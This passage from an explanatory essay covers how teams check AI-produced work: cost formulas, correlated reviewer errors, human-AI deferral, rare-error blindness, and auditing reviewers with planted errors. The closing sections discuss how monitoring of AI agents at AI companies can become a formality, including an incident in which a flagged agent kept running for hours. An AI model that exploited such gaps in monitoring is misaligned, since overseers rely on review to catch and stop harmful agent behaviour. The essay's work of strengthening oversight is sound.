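where c is the cost of checking, L is the loss from a missed error and R is the cost of a false alarm. As before, p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The formula leaves out the cost of correcting an error once somebody has found it.

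The inputs in the following example are invented. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong, a missed error costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $50. The tool for the last two rows could be a program that searches the answer for key words from the question.

| Claim | Checker | c | d | f | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation is right | Person | $20 | 60% | 10% | $64.75 |
| A calculation is right | Tool | $0.50 | 95% | 2% | $6.45 |
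| The answer addresses the question | Person | $20 | 80% | 10% | $44.75 |
| The answer addresses the question | Tool | $0.50 | 10% | 2% | $91.45 |

When a person checks a calculation, the $64.75 expected cost consists of $20 for the check, $40 for missed errors and $4.75 for false alarms. Without any check, the expected cost would be $100. The tool costs about a tenth as much as the person for the calculation, but twice as much for the claim that the answer addresses the question. On that claim, it is as fast as it is on the calculation and raises as few false alarms, but it misses nine errors in ten.

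The right choice also depends on how much a missed error costs. If it cost $500 instead of $2,000, having a person check whether the answer addresses the question would cost $29.75 per claim, and not checking would cost $25.

Having a person repeat the tool's work is rarely worthwhile, and their time is better spent checking the inputs. Once the tool has passed a calculation, there is only about a 0.27% chance that the calculation is wrong. Spending $20 to have a person check it again prevents an expected loss of about $3, assuming they are as likely to catch the errors the tool missed as any others.

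The formula also gives the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, which is about 2% for the person who checks calculations. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar threshold and points out that a team has to establish the error rate before relying on it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of claims are wrong, a team has to check about 150 claims without finding an error if its checks catch every error, or about 250 if they catch 60% of them.

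### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two people check the same claims, each misses 40% of the errors, and an objection from either is enough to stop a claim. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they miss the same errors, they still miss 40%.

Even an independent second checker may not be worth paying for. If each person wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, two independent people will flag 19% between them. With the invented costs for a calculation, two people would cost about $65 per claim, which is no better than one.

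Real checkers fall between these extremes. If two checkers each miss 40% and the correlation between their misses is φ, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.24φ. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people and two AI models to 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether a plan was safe. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between a group of three people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models. At these correlations, the share that both miss would be about 26% and 30%, respectively. These figures are rough because the correlations cover every kind of wrong answer, including false alarms.

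Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

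Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on other material, where ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training runs didn't remove the shared errors.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) seems to contradict this. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

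The two results are compatible because Kohli counted votes, while Litvak counted an error as found if any system mentioned it. But pooling objections produces a lot of comments to sort through. The eleven systems that Litvak ranks made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Using several AI reviewers is therefore a good way to collect possible errors for somebody to check, but their agreement that a claim is right is weak evidence.

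People who check only the claims an AI reviewer flags can't catch the errors it misses. Suppose the reviewer flags 80% of the errors and people recognise 60% of those as real. Together they catch 48% of the errors, whereas people with the same recognition rate would catch 60% by reading every claim.

### Combining people with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers in which people worked on tasks with generative AI. On average, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The same researchers had found a gap of 0.23 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

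So adding a person to a good AI reviewer, or an AI reviewer to a good person, won't necessarily do better than either one alone. The comparison is a little harsh on combinations, because picking the better performer after seeing the results also rewards luck. AI agents did nearly all the searching and reading for the review, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That supports assigning claims separately instead of having everyone check everything, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

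One way to divide the work is to let an AI decide the cases it is confident about and give the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from AI answers (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). An AI with a search engine judged each sentence's accuracy 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of verdicts that agreed. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

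On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and the evidence it had picked out, but not its verdict. Showing them the verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate.

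Shi and colleagues used confidence to choose between human and AI answers on harder questions, and got worse results. People scored 62.5% and the better AI model 65.3%, but they made different mistakes, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Across 260 setups, the best confidence rule for each scored on average 0.3 points lower than using the better source alone. The AI's confidence was probably too weak a guide to which answers were right, since one model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 73% of the time.

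Help from an AI also made people worse at correcting its mistakes. When the AI suggested three answers, people's accuracy on questions that the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that tracked only that would have missed the problem. People may correct more of the AI's mistakes if they record their own verdict before seeing the AI's.

If an AI reviewer's confidence is reliable, costs can determine when to defer to a person. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy in this case has two cut-offs. Suppose the reviewer gives a claim a probability w of being right, and a person can settle it for $20. With the invented costs above, accepting the claim unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − w) × $2,000, and rejecting it unchecked has an expected cost of w × $50. The cheapest policy is to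 accept the claim if w is above 99%, reject it if w is below 40%, and otherwise ask the person.

This saves work only if the reviewer's probabilities vary. If the reviewer gives every claim 95%, every claim goes to the person. Kiyani and colleagues also send a small random share of the confident cases for the better check. Without these spot checks, nobody would notice if the reviewer became confidently wrong.

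*READY or Not* (2026) points out that the number of cases an AI defers does not measure how well people handle them. A team also cannot predict the review workload from the AI's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

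### When errors are rare

As models improve, their checkers see fewer errors, which can make them more likely to miss the ones that remain. The best evidence comes from people who search images for rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

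*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things showed no reliable change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no detectable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate.

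Some of this caution is reasonable. If 1% of claims are wrong, and a checker catches 60% of the wrong claims but also flags 10% of the correct ones, about 94% of their objections will be mistaken. But in the invented example a missed error is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, so the checker should still object readily.

Adding more people can make the problem worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. A vote amplifies whatever most people do, so if each of seven people independently misses 60% of the targets, the majority misses 71%.

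AI reviewers can also miss more errors when they're told that errors are rare. Lijo had one AI check the nine figures in each of another AI's briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. A prompt for an AI reviewer shouldn't describe the author as reliable unless somebody has measured the author's error rate.

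*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Epping and colleagues had more success in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. People received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. When the share of cancerous cells in those images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, where the share stayed at 20%, but raised more false alarms.

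Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, groups answering yes or no missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities and the researchers corrected those probabilities using the images with known answers, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

All of these human studies used pictures, so we don't know how large the effect is for people reading arguments or code. But it would be risky to assume that someone who catches 80% of errors in a test where half the claims are wrong will also catch 80% at work, where perhaps one claim in fifty is wrong.

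### Auditing with planted errors

A team can apply Leike's method of planting errors to its own work. Someone who knows the subject copies claims the team has already verified and puts one realistic error into some of the copies. All the copies go through the normal process with everything else. The team removes the copies afterwards so that no planted error ends up in a finished product.

Some fields where misses are dangerous already test their checkers on cases with known answers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them.

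If the checkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. Across that range, having a person check a calculation in the earlier example would cost between about $53 and $79, so the tool would still be the clear choice at $6.45. The interval is too wide to show whether one person is slightly better than another. Halving its width would take about 200 planted errors. The share of unaltered copies that the checkers flag gives the false-alarm rate in the same way.

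The team needs to know how often a reviewer catches each kind of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer caught 53% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of planted citation errors. Its overall rate was 41%. A team that relied on the overall rate might not realise it needed someone else to check the citations.

Anyone testing the checking process should plant errors in the work before the first checker sees it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted errors that get past both the AI monitors and the people who check after them. A test that gives people only the claims an AI has flagged can't measure how many errors the AI missed.

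Planted errors don't show how many real errors there are, so the team also needs to thoroughly check a random sample of ordinary claims. An AI's stated confidence can help choose the sample, even if it is poorly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes grouping answers by confidence and checking some from each group, a method that estimated overall accuracy with little bias.

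### How planted errors can mislead

The planted errors may be too easy to find. AI models found nearly all of Litvak's first set, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. All seven errors that no system found were omissions. An audit that only changes numbers and words would not have revealed this weakness.

Planted errors can also be hard to find yet differ from the ones that occur naturally. Litvak planted errors from many categories equally and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If a team has records of past errors, it can plant similar ones and weight the results by how often each kind occurred. But those records include only errors that somebody found, so they probably underrepresent the kinds that people often miss.

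Checkers may notice that a planted flaw looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airport screeners rated 24% of the projected threat images as unrealistic. A sentence planted in AI-written text could likewise stand out if its style is different. People who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how often people detect real ones.

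Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 2% of the claims are naturally wrong and the team plants enough errors to raise that to 20%, the checkers may become more willing to object. The measured detection rate will then be too high for ordinary work, but the checkers may also catch more real errors while the planting continues, which is partly why airports use projected threats. A team that wants an accurate measurement should plant few errors and collect results over a longer time. If it wants to keep people alert, it can plant more, but it shouldn't apply that detection rate to periods without planting.

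Immediate feedback could make checkers less alert. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less willing to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there was no target. Feedback after a batch that contains many planted errors is more promising.

### When to measure again

No study has established how often a team should repeat these audits. A new audit makes sense whenever the team changes the model that writes the work, the AI reviewer or its instructions, or the type of work. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a team should also audit on a schedule.

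Planting about four errors a week gives 50 in three months, which is enough to detect a large decline in the share caught. Comparing consecutive quarters can reliably reveal a fall from 60% to 30%, but a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be chance. People need regular audits too, because the effect of AI help on participants in Jain and colleagues' study changed with practice.

A team can test whether a new division of work is an improvement by comparing it with the old one on time spent and errors left in the finished work. The person counting the errors should not know which arrangement produced them. In an example from Lijo, a change saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

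### Signs that review has become a formality

A team can often tell from its records that people have stopped checking properly. If 5% of 1,000 claims are wrong, a reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% should flag about 125 of them. If the reviewer flags only five, either they have missed at least 45 of the 50 errors or the claims contain far fewer errors than the team believes. The team can plant errors among the claims to find out which is true.

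Review time is another clue. Someone who approves long documents as quickly as short ones, or whose reviewing time stays the same when the workload doubles, may not be checking carefully. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on tracking how far AI companies automate their own research, suggests recording whether and how people reviewed each output, and when anyone found a fault in it. If most faults turn up after approval, reviewers aren't catching much.

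A growing backlog puts pressure on reviewers to approve things unread. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that automated monitoring of its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 of them. At that pace, 5,000 flags needing human review after an incident would take nearly two years, though the company could presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

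Reviewing only a small share of cases doesn't prove that the review is poor, because the filtering may select the cases that matter most. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test at any company of whether the people who review the cases selected by such monitors catch planted flaws. They suggest also planting flawed proposals among the decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run, and reporting how often people overrule those proposals.

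Review also achieves little if nobody acts on it in time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.
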